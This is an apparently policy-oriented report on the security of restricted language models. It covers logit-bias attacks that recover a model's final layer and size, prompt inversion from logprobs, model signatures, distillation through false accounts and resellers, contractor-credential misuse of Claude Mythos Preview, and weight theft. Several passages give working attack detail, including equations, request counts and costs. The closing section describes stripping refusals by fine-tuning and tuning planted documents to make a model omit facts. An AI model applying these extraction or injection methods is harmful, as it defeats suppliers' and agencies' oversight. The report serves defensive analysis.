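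Add-on weights make it much easier to correct the mistake of training on a secret file. If the file went only into an add-on, the main model never learned from it, so the agency can delete every copy of the add-on and train a new one from the clean files. If the file went into the main model, the agency should go back to weights saved before that training began, and treat the model as secret until then.

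## Recovering part of a model through its public interface

A model's answers can reveal some of its weights as well as some of its training text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They sent ordinary paid requests through the API (application programming interface), which lets other software use a model. OpenAI had given them permission, and they deleted the data afterwards. Theirs was the first published attack to extract precise information about the weights of a commercial language model.

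### How the scores reveal the final layer

Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The final layer turns this list into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

If the vocabulary has l tokens and the hidden vector has h numbers, the final layer is a table of weights, W, with l rows and h columns. For a hidden vector x, the list of logits z is

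z = Wx

To get a token's logit, the processor multiplies each number in that token's row by the matching number in x and adds the results. W has many more rows than columns because l is much larger than h. Meta's first Llama models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, and an attacker sends it three prompts.

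| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, x = (1, 2) | Prompt B, x = (3, 1) | Prompt C, x = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −1 |

The attacker can see the scores but not W or the hidden vectors. The scores alone show that those for prompt C equal 0.6 times those for A minus 0.2 times those for B. For token 4, that is 0.6 × 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1. The scores for any further prompt would also be a mixture of those for A and B, because each hidden vector has only two numbers. The attacker concludes that h is 2. Against a real model, the attacker keeps sending prompts until all new scores are mixtures of the earlier ones, which happens after h prompts.

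A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits a table into separate directions and gives each a size, called its singular value. The number of nonzero singular values is the number of independent directions. For the scores above, the singular values are about 7.6, 3.2 and 0, so there are two. In a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into very small numbers, so the attacker sorts the values from largest to smallest and looks for the largest proportional drop between neighbours. When Carlini and colleagues tested the open-weight model Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden vector has 2,048 numbers, the drop came after the 2,047th value. For GPT-2 Small they got 757, and found that the model effectively uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

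The decomposition also gives the attacker a version of W. In the example, the attacker could use the columns for A and B in place of W, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). The hidden vector for prompt C would be (0.6, −0.2) instead of (0, 1), but the scores would be the same. In general, the attacker gets W multiplied by an unknown table G with h rows and h columns. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly in this way from a transformer, the standard design for language models. When they allowed for G, their tables for ada and babbage differed from OpenAI's real weights by a typical error of less than 0.001.

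### Getting the scores from five probabilities

No commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also had a logit bias setting, which adds a number to the score of any token the user chooses. According to OpenAI's help page, a bias of −100 usually blocks a token and a bias of 100 makes the model choose only that token.

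A token's logprob is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token in that answer. The difference between two logprobs therefore equals the difference between the two logits. The attacker notes the likeliest token, R, then adds a large bias B to some other token, i, to push it into the top five. The two reported logprobs, y, give the original gap between the scores:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

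If B is 10 and the API reports −0.01 for token i and −7.01 for R, token i leads R by 7 with the bias, so its true score is 3 below R's. R takes one of the five places in each response, leaving four for new tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the attacker needs 25,000 requests to get all the scores for one prompt. Finding h alone takes fewer requests per prompt, since scores for slightly more than h tokens are enough.

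| OpenAI model | Length of hidden vector | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five lengths were correct. The researchers' estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to the "instruct" version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much.

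Carlini and colleagues kept the GPT-3.5 lengths secret at OpenAI's request, but a second team independently found the same weakness and published an estimate. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, saw the singular values of gpt-3.5-turbo drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true length was 4,096, because developers tend to choose powers of two and corrupted answers would inflate the count. The guess is plausible, but the measurement shows only that the length is at most about 4,650. OpenAI's API also returned one of several slightly different answers when a request was repeated, so the team had to sort the answers into groups before combining them.

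### Why the rest of the model stayed secret

The final layer is a small part of a large model. In Llama 3 70B, it has 8,192 columns and 128,256 rows, which is about 1.05 billion of the model's 70 billion weights. An attacker who has only W cannot run the model, because turning a prompt into a hidden vector requires the earlier layers.

The method also works only on the final layer. That layer just multiplies and adds, so a mixture of hidden vectors produces the same mixture of scores. The earlier layers include non-linear steps, where this is no longer true. On their web page, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers answer "Probably not" to the question of whether an extension of the attack could recover the whole model. Theorists have since studied whether queries could recover the weights of attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens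 to each other. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) reports progress in a simplified setting and claims no immediate implications for real models.

An attacker mostly learns the length of the hidden vector, which gives a rough idea of the model's size and running costs. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences from knowing the layer itself, though it might help with other attacks. The danger is even smaller on a classified network. Outsiders can't send requests there, and an insider would be conspicuous, because the system logs every request and even measuring ada's hidden vector took up to two million of them.

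### How the companies changed their interfaces

The researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combine logit bias with logprobs. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

The restriction means the attack needs more requests, but does not prevent it. An attacker without logprobs can gradually raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, and the size of the bias then reveals the gap between the scores. The best version needed 3.7 requests per score, compared with a quarter of a request for the original attack. Removing logit bias would stop both versions, but customers use it to block unwanted words and keep answers in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the scores, which could make the model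 less useful, and padding the final layer with fake dimensions so that an attacker measures the wrong length.

Honest users noticed OpenAI's change at once. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one developer found that the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported logprobs. The developer had been using the bias to make the list of top logprobs show only certain tokens. Someone could use this method to compare a model's confidence in the options of a multiple-choice question, for example. OpenAI lengthened the list from five tokens to 20 at about the same time, according to a user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. That would have helped whenever the tokens a developer wanted were among the 20 most likely.

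Newer models expose less through their interfaces. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user who relied on logprobs to score the model's confidence asked for an alternative, and another noted that OpenAI's reasoning models had never provided logprobs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested later versions usually got the chosen token's logprob, but requesting logprobs for alternative tokens often caused a server error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, on Google's forum, J_Kvt asked why these models returned no logprobs and was told that this was intended for all Gemini 3 models. In another Google thread, logit bias was treated as a feature request. Forum users can see only how the interfaces behave, and the companies may have had reasons other than this attack.

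Without logprobs, it is harder to tell how sure a model is. Logprobs can show in a single request that two assessments are almost tied, which otherwise takes repeated sampling. They measure how likely the next token is, not how likely a claim is to be true, but they are still a useful warning. An agency that runs a model on its own network has less reason to hide logprobs than a company serving the public, and could ask its supplier to keep them available to trusted software.

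### Estimating a model's size today

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tried to measure models through an API that shows only the logprob of the token just chosen and doesn't allow logit bias. Their method, NightVision, uses prompts made of characters such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, which spread the model's choices over a wide range of tokens. They ran thousands of these prompts many times each to collect logprobs for the same set of tokens under many prompts. This let them count the independent directions much as Carlini and colleagues had.

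On 32 open-weight models, NightVision's estimate of the hidden vector's length was off by 23 per cent on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10 per cent for 12. Ellis and colleagues also timed how long models took to start answering very long prompts, because this delay grows with the number of layers. If they already knew the hidden vector's length, they could use the delay to estimate the total size of models with at least three billion parameters, with an average error of about 53 per cent.

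The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times the cost of the 2024 method. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a rough estimate would cost $400,000. The timings also came from the researchers' own servers, and a busy commercial service would be harder to time. The interface restrictions have therefore worked fairly well against this kind of measurement, although a state could afford the attack.

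A much cheaper method uses memorised text to estimate a model's size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models short fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and checked whether they supplied the next word. Larger models do better because they memorise more. The test takes 123,000 prompts and a few million tokens, and needs no logprobs. Nikolić calibrated it on 19 open-weight models of known size, then estimated each model's size using only the other 18. Every estimate was within a factor of two.

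Those 19 models use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of theirs, so Nikolić gives only a minimum size for them. All 16 minimums he could check were correct, but some were far below the model's actual size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, for example, has a trillion parameters, and its minimum was 111 billion.

For closed models, the minimums were 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. These figures don't establish that GPT-5.4 is the smallest of the three, since it got the same minimum as MiMo-V2-Pro. The figure of 405 billion, which several models share, is the size of the largest model Nikolić had for comparison. Training a model not to recite famous texts would also lower its result. Still, the method shows that restricting logprobs cannot completely hide a model's size, because the text of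 its answers contains some of the evidence.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

The instructions and documents that software adds to a user's question may be more sensitive than the model's size. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a second model to work backwards from logprobs to the prompt that produced them. Like the 2024 attacks, their method uses the fact that all the scores depend on only h numbers. Logprobs for about h vocabulary tokens therefore contain all the information in the full list, which makes it practical to collect that information for many tokens of an answer instead of one.

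They recovered 51 per cent of hidden prompts word for word from Llama 2 Chat, an older open-weight model, compared with 23 per cent for the best earlier method. For requests to write code, the rate rose from 17 to 60 per cent. Llama 3 was harder, and they recovered 33 per cent of the first type of prompt. Standing instructions written by a developer were harder still: the method recovered about a third of their words, judged by a score that also penalises wrong guesses, and about half at best after the researchers adapted it with 50 examples.

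These tests used instructions rather than long reports, so they don't show that anyone could reconstruct a retrieved intelligence document. The attack also needs log probabilities for thousands of chosen tokens, and Nazir and colleagues say that removing logit bias blocks it. A more limited attack may be possible from text alone. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers an attacker who sees one answer and tries to recover the user's prompt, and another who questions a service repeatedly to recover its standing instructions.

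An agency that turns on logprobs for its own software can easily reduce the risk by removing them before passing an answer to anyone who isn't allowed to read the prompt. Otherwise, a reviewer could clear the text for release without realising that the attached logprobs contain clues to a secret prompt.

### Signatures that identify a model

A model's owner or customers can also use the pattern in its scores to tell which model produced an answer. In the four-token example, the third score always equals the first plus the second. Scores of (1, 1, 3, 0) break this rule, so they must have come from another model. Real models' scores follow thousands of such rules. Finlayson and colleagues found in 2024 that the rules differed even between successive versions saved during one model's training.

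Customers can use this to detect changes. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but still fit the old rules, the provider has probably changed its hidden instructions or retrained only some of the earlier layers. If the rules change too, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. The team therefore argued that providers should regard the leak as a feature and keep it. That was a reasonable view of the 2024 attack, which revealed little that could hurt a provider, but the same access also makes hidden prompts easier to recover.

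This signature can be faked, because someone who can query the model can learn its rules and adjust another model's scores to fit them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes one that is much harder to fake. Nearly all language models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the final layer, a step left out of the example above. If the vectors have two numbers, those of equal length lie on a circle, which W stretches into an ellipse. The same principle applies to vectors with thousands of numbers. Every set of scores lies on the model's own ellipse, so anyone who knows the ellipse can check whether a single set came from that model. In a test with four open-weight models, scores were closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to any other model's by several orders of magnitude.

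A forger would apparently have to find the ellipse first. Finding it for a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8.4 million complete sets of scores. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at September 2025 prices, and that the calculation for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. They warn that the time estimate is a rough extrapolation and that someone may find a faster method.

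They suggest that a developer could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, which could settle disputes over whether the model produced a harmful answer. A military investigator could use the same method on an answer from a contractor's service. However, the service would have to keep or return the full list of logprobs, and suppliers have been withdrawing even partial lists.

### Detecting a swapped or copied model

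A provider might secretly replace a model to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells access to Llama 3.1 405B but serves the 70B version, or a compressed copy of the 405B model. An agency that runs its own servers can check the signed fingerprint of the weight file. When a contractor runs the model, the agency sees only the answers and can't use the fingerprint to confirm which file the contractor loaded.

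Testing the answers is unreliable against a dishonest provider, who could recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model, or mix the real model's answers with a substitute's. Compression is especially hard to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which methods that identify a model by its writing style missed compressed copies. Compression can undo unlearning, so failing to detect it is a security problem as well as a quality one.

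The test proposed in that paper compares the service's answers with those of a trusted copy. If both come from the same model, the service's answer should be no more likely to rank near the top or bottom of the trusted copy's answers than anywhere else. Its developers tried the test on models that had been compressed, fine-tuned or replaced with a different one. An agency with its own approved copy could run such a test using its analysts' everyday questions, which a contractor would find hard to tell apart from real work.

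Signatures offer less protection to a developer whose weights have been stolen. A thief who offers the model to the public can withhold the logprobs or change the model's signature by fine-tuning it slightly. A model distilled from another's answers has its own final layer, so its scores wouldn't carry the original's signature.

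## False accounts and borrowed credentials: copying and using restricted models

Distilling a model means training another model on its answers. A developer can do this with just an account, without access to the model's weights or logprobs and without getting past a firewall. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that outsiders were using a restricted Anthropic model with the help of a contractor's access.

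### How one model learns from another

The developer of the new model (the student) picks a skill and writes thousands of prompts that exercise it. Software sends the prompts to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. The developer throws out the bad answers, for example by keeping only code that passes its tests, and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

During fine-tuning, the software looks at each token the teacher wrote and checks how probable the student thought it was. For an answer of n tokens, the student's error is

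L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. A token that the student rated at 20 per cent adds 1.61 to the error, and one that it rated at 80 per cent adds only 0.22. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce L, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

With the teacher's logprobs, the student could also learn which other tokens the teacher had nearly chosen, so suppliers make distillation less efficient by withdrawing them. But a small amount of text is enough to train a student. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's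 o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and ended up with 10,750 examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

A teacher can also grade. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores each one against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The teacher may return only a number, and the requests look like routine grading to its owner.

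### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of false accounts across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

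| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision and control of a computer | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
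| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the coordination of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller but more inventive. Some of its prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it, step by step. That reasoning may not match how any model reached the answer, but it is useful for teaching a student model to reason.

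Each account sent about 700 requests on average over the whole period, which a programmer could easily send in ordinary work. The individual prompts did not look suspicious either. Anthropic's example is an instruction to Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Such a prompt became evidence of copying only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

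Anthropic hasn't published the records behind this evidence, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. It also competes with the three companies and campaigns for tighter controls on chip sales to China. Still, the attribution is probably right, because the details are specific and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The totals are less certain, because at least one reseller mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and the count depends on how the two were separated.

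TechInformed reported in February that none of the three companies had replied publicly or to the press. The accusations have since widened. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that OpenAI and Google also argue that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced abilities faster and more cheaply. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok "since at least late 2024", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, all named in the advisory, did not immediately comment. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*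 adds MiniMax and StepFun to the list.

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic described a much larger campaign. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If the accounts shared that load evenly, each sent over 800 exchanges in a day, more than the February accounts averaged in total. Accounts that active should have been easier to spot, so it is a little surprising that the campaign lasted three months.

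### What the copy gains and what it lacks

A student model learns the skills that its developer collected examples of, and little else. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefit is very uneven, but can be massive for a skill that a laboratory has no established way of training, because a little data from the best model saves much of the work of catching up. Reuters found that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

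Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have closed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counting exchanges doesn't settle the question, because a student model may learn more from 150,000 carefully chosen answers than from millions of routine ones. A fair test would train the same model with and without the teacher's data, but nobody outside these companies can do that for their main models.

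Anthropic's main security argument is that copies lack the original's safeguards. A developer who wants Claude's coding skill collects answers about code, so the training data contains few or no examples of Claude refusing to help with a weapon. But the developer can add refusals of its own, and DeepSeek evidently wanted some, since it had Claude write safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Weak safeguards are therefore largely the copier's choice. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) states the argument more carefully than the February post did, saying that distilled models "have, in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards".

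Anthropic says Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, distilled the cyber skills of leading American models while developing its model GLM-5.3. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that an American testing centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far, able to build complete exploits. Because the model's weights are public, no supplier can ban an attacker from using it.

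### Where ordinary use ends

Distillation isn't illegal, and developers widely use it, most often to make smaller versions of their own models. Distilling a competitor's model, however, can breach its terms of use. OpenAI restricts customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. Yet the Shanghai team published how it had used o1's answers, and Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly benign, such as when a developer uses a model to clean up data it already has. Reuters reports that Chinese developers have asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use from organised collection.

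China's Commerce Ministry called the American accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry alleged double standards, because some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. But China's open-source models are open to foreign companies, as the ministry also pointed out, so the two cases aren't closely comparable. The ministry would have had a better case if it had cited training data, since Meta used the pirated Books3 collection.

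The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reports it, doesn't mention false accounts. A rule against them would be clearer than a rule against distillation. A supplier can't tell from one answer whether the customer will read it or train on it, but using a false name, evading a regional ban and running 20,000 accounts under one operator are deceptive whatever the purpose. A rule against these practices wouldn't affect the Shanghai project. It also wouldn't cover a large company that openly distilled a rival's model under its own name, and the rival's only remedy would be to enforce its contract.

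### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor's access

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to a small group of partners that included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a group of outsiders had been using the model almost since its release. The Next Web describes them as members of a private Discord channel who collect information about unreleased models.

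One member of the group had some access to Anthropic's systems through a job with one of its contractors. The group still had to find the model, and guessed its location from Anthropic's past practices, which it knew about from data that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI models. Fortune (2026), following Bloomberg, reports that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, so the access was almost certainly real, but it is harder for outsiders to confirm that the use was harmless.

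Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The group reportedly still had access on 23 April, and the April reports don't say how or when that access ended.

If guessing an address was enough to reach the model, the contractor's credentials must have given access to more than the job required, or the system didn't check them again for Mythos. Both faults are common and fixable. An agency should assume that outsiders will learn a restricted model's address, and should make the server check that each user is authorised to use that particular model.

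No one has reported that the group took the weights, so Anthropic could in principle end the access by closing the account. But even temporary access can allow a lot of damage. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese-backed group had used Claude to run cyberattacks, with AI agents doing 80 to 90 per cent of each operation. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion, according to ISACA, the association of IT auditors. The Chinese-backed group was misusing a commercially available product, not one that Anthropic had held back.

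### Resold access

People who have neither a contractor's job nor an account can buy access from someone else. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by AI agents. It attributed the attacks' low cost largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency didn't estimate how many attackers used resold access and how many used open models. The difference matters because closing every reseller wouldn't stop attackers from using open models.

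A reseller hides the buyer from the supplier, which sees the reseller's account and payment card instead. Banning that account has little effect on the buyer, since the reseller has others. The buyer also takes a risk, because every prompt passes through the reseller's computers and the answer may come from a cheaper model than the one advertised.

Customers can also use a resold model without knowing it. Anthropic alleged in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent their customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on the replies. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information. The Tribune reports that one request to Moonshot's Kimi, for an analysis of surveillance camera footage, was linked to the Chinese military. That request reached an American company. An agency that buys answers from a contractor's service could have its own questions passed on in the same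 way.

Forwarding real conversations also defeats the method that exposed the February campaigns. Anthropic had learned to recognise repetitive, narrowly aimed prompts, but real customers ask about many different things in their own words.

### What the defences achieve

Rate limits are the easiest defence both to set up and to evade. To collect three million answers a day under a daily limit of 100 per account, a distiller would need 30,000 accounts, not many more than the largest network Anthropic has described. The limit still helps, because opening more accounts gives identity checks more chances to catch the distiller. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC recommends rate limits and slower sign-ups for people with disposable email addresses. The advice is for organisations that agents attack, but model suppliers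 can use the same measures.

Anthropic has tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types fraudsters had exploited most. It hasn't published how many false accounts this stopped. Checks at sign-up also miss genuine customers who share their access. The American agencies accused Chinese companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

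The best evidence concerns the defences that Anthropic announced in October, which protect Claude's reasoning, the working that it writes before an answer. Distillers value this most because it shows a student how to break a problem down and correct mistakes. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* gives the details:

- Software that uses Claude normally sends the earlier conversation back with each new request, and distillers could alter it to coax out hidden reasoning. With two recent models, API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer change certain parts of it. Older models, which have weaker protection, can no longer read the newer models' reasoning.
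- Two classifiers look for attempts to extract the reasoning, directly or indirectly.
- Anthropic links signals from many accounts, such as payment methods, wording and timing, and bans whole networks, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign. It also charges for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive.

Anthropic says these measures have cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extract by 90 to 99 per cent, but it measured this on its own platform. Distillers may have moved to other suppliers, or found a method that Anthropic doesn't yet recognise and so can't count. The figure also excludes Claude's final answers, which distillers can still train on.

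Even a 99 per cent cut may leave enough to be useful. A 90 per cent cut to the exchanges in the Alibaba campaign would leave 15 million, about as many as in the three February campaigns together. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million, far more than the 10,750 the Shanghai team needed. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measures tokens of reasoning, not exchanges, but it suggests that the defences mainly hinder the very large campaigns.

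Safeguards can also block honest customers' requests. Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that applies to single requests, a company that sends 10,000 harmless requests a day could have up to ten blocked, and might have to pay for them. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue, which a supplier with less money might not do.

Anthropic shares the technical traces of these campaigns, known as indicators, with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing them has helped confirm who was behind some accounts, and it is the only defence described here that addresses distillers who move to another supplier. No published figures show how many campaigns this sharing has stopped.

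Hardware-bound credentials work against theft. A chip in a card or laptop holds a secret key that never leaves it. At each login, the server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. A thief with only a password can't log in. An ordinary API key lacks this protection because it is a string of characters that anyone can copy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that in December the NCSC again recommended passkeys, which rely on the same kind of signature, though some can be copied between a person's devices. But a reseller with a genuine device can still pass customers' requests through it, and a contractor can log in properly and then let friends use the session.

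The Mythos case calls for an audit of suppliers instead. Anthropic would need to list every contractor account, find out which models each can reach, and remove any access the work doesn't require. It would also have to treat anything that leaked from Mercor as public knowledge. However, an audit only covers access at the time it is done, and a contractor can hire somebody new the next day.

### US law and policy by December 2026

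In July the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and the Entity List were both "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with certain technology without a licence. The same month, Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu with Chinese regulators, who said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that as of mid-October the American government had listed no company for distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it.

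Congress had not passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by mid-November. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports both the bill and Entity List sanctions, and argues that they would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. A listing could hurt a company that needs American chips. It would do less to keep that company from using Claude unless the penalty reached resellers, since Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese companies and the accused ones allegedly got access anyway.

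Chip controls have moved faster. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that on 3 December three more bills on chips and chip-making equipment cleared the last political obstacle to being added to the annual defence bill, though they were not yet law.

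Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because a company needs advanced chips to exploit what it collects on a large scale. That seems right for training on 151 million exchanges, but it is much less true of fine-tuning an existing model on 10,000 examples, which takes comparatively little computing.

### The same defences on a classified network

| Defence | On a commercial service | On a classified network |
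|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The supplier checks strangers | The agency has already vetted each user |
| Hardware-bound credentials | Optional for many customers | The agency can require them for everyone |
| Rate limits | The supplier sets them | The agency sets them |
| Behavioural detection | The supplier compares all its customers | The agency compares only its own users |
| Shared indicators | Suppliers exchange them quickly | The agency can import them, but must review what it sends out |
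| Altered outputs | The supplier can change them at any time | Only what the supplier built in before delivery |
| Supplier audits | The supplier checks its contractors | The agency must check the supplier and the contractors of both |

An agency that issues every account itself faces little risk from an attack that relies on 24,000 false ones. But Anthropic can't monitor Claude Gov's traffic, so the government has to spot any user who is collecting answers to train another model, and it has far less traffic to learn from than Anthropic has. OpenAI may be able to help with this on its own classified deployments if its cleared staff can see enough of the traffic.

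The agency may also hold more of the data that distillers want, because whoever runs the model server can record every token the model generates, including the reasoning that a commercial service hides. If the log stores that reasoning, an insider could copy it as training data without prompting the model. At 1,000 words each, 10,750 examples come to about 65 megabytes of text, which fits on a memory stick.

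Few insiders would bother to copy a restricted model as long as a reseller can offer a similar commercial one for a small fee. They would have more reason to copy a model that its developer had trained on secret files or trained to refuse less, if it could do something the commercial version can't. A student model trained on its answers could learn secrets as well as skills, and would run on a computer outside the agency's control.

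Contractors are the more likely weak point. Before a model reaches SIPRNet, the supplier and its contractors handle it on internet-connected systems, where an outsider could use a colleague's login and a good guess to gain access, as the Mythos group did.

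## Stealing the weight file: the SL5 security standard

Anthropic could still cut off the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's login, because their questions went to a system it controlled. Someone who copies a model's weight file can run the model on their own machines without a login. The developer then cannot log their questions, limit how many they ask or take the copy back.

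The stolen copy also lacks most of the safeguards. Filters are separate programs that the thief can leave out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but the thief can weaken them by fine-tuning, as Betley and colleagues did when they trained a model to comply with harmful requests. A foreign intelligence service could also use the copy to rehearse attacks on an agency that runs the same model. It could privately test thousands of versions of a planted document and send only the one that reliably made the model leave a certain bridge out of its summary.

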